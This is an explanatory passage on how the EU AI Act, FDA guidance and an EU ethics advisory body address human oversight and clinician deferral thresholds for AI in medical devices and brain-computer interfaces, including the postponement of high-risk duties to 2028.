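The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for medical devices. The high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*), including most medical devices with AI (Arthur Cox, *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*). The Act does not regulate brain-computer interfaces as such, but it covers AI systems that make them work, partly through the rules for medical devices (*Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*).

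Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires designers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. It does not require evidence that referring uncertain cases to a person reduces errors. The Act also requires testing against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. A regulator could apply this requirement to a deferral threshold, but a manufacturer might pass by testing only the software, without measuring how clinicians decide the deferred cases.

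Technical standards could make the requirements more specific, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk AI systems, on quality management. The requirements may also change before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, except for any it decides to apply, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

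In the US, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance is not binding, so it can recommend such evidence but not require it, though the agency can still ask for evidence when it reviews a particular device. In 2021, the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK recommended that developers pay attention to how well a person and an AI system perform together, which is what a test of deferral should measure. The FDA also accepts advance plans for how a manufacturer will change an AI device and check the result. Such plans are also recommended in the UK breast-screening study, and one could in principle cover resetting the threshold at each new hospital.

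The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on AI and neurotechnology in September 2026. Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* focuses on the systems of devices, data and companies that collect and reuse brain data. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists its five recommendations, which include stronger protection for brain data and a review of whether existing EU laws are adequate. The recommendations are advisory and would not bind manufacturers, and none mentions confidence thresholds or passing decisions to a clinician.
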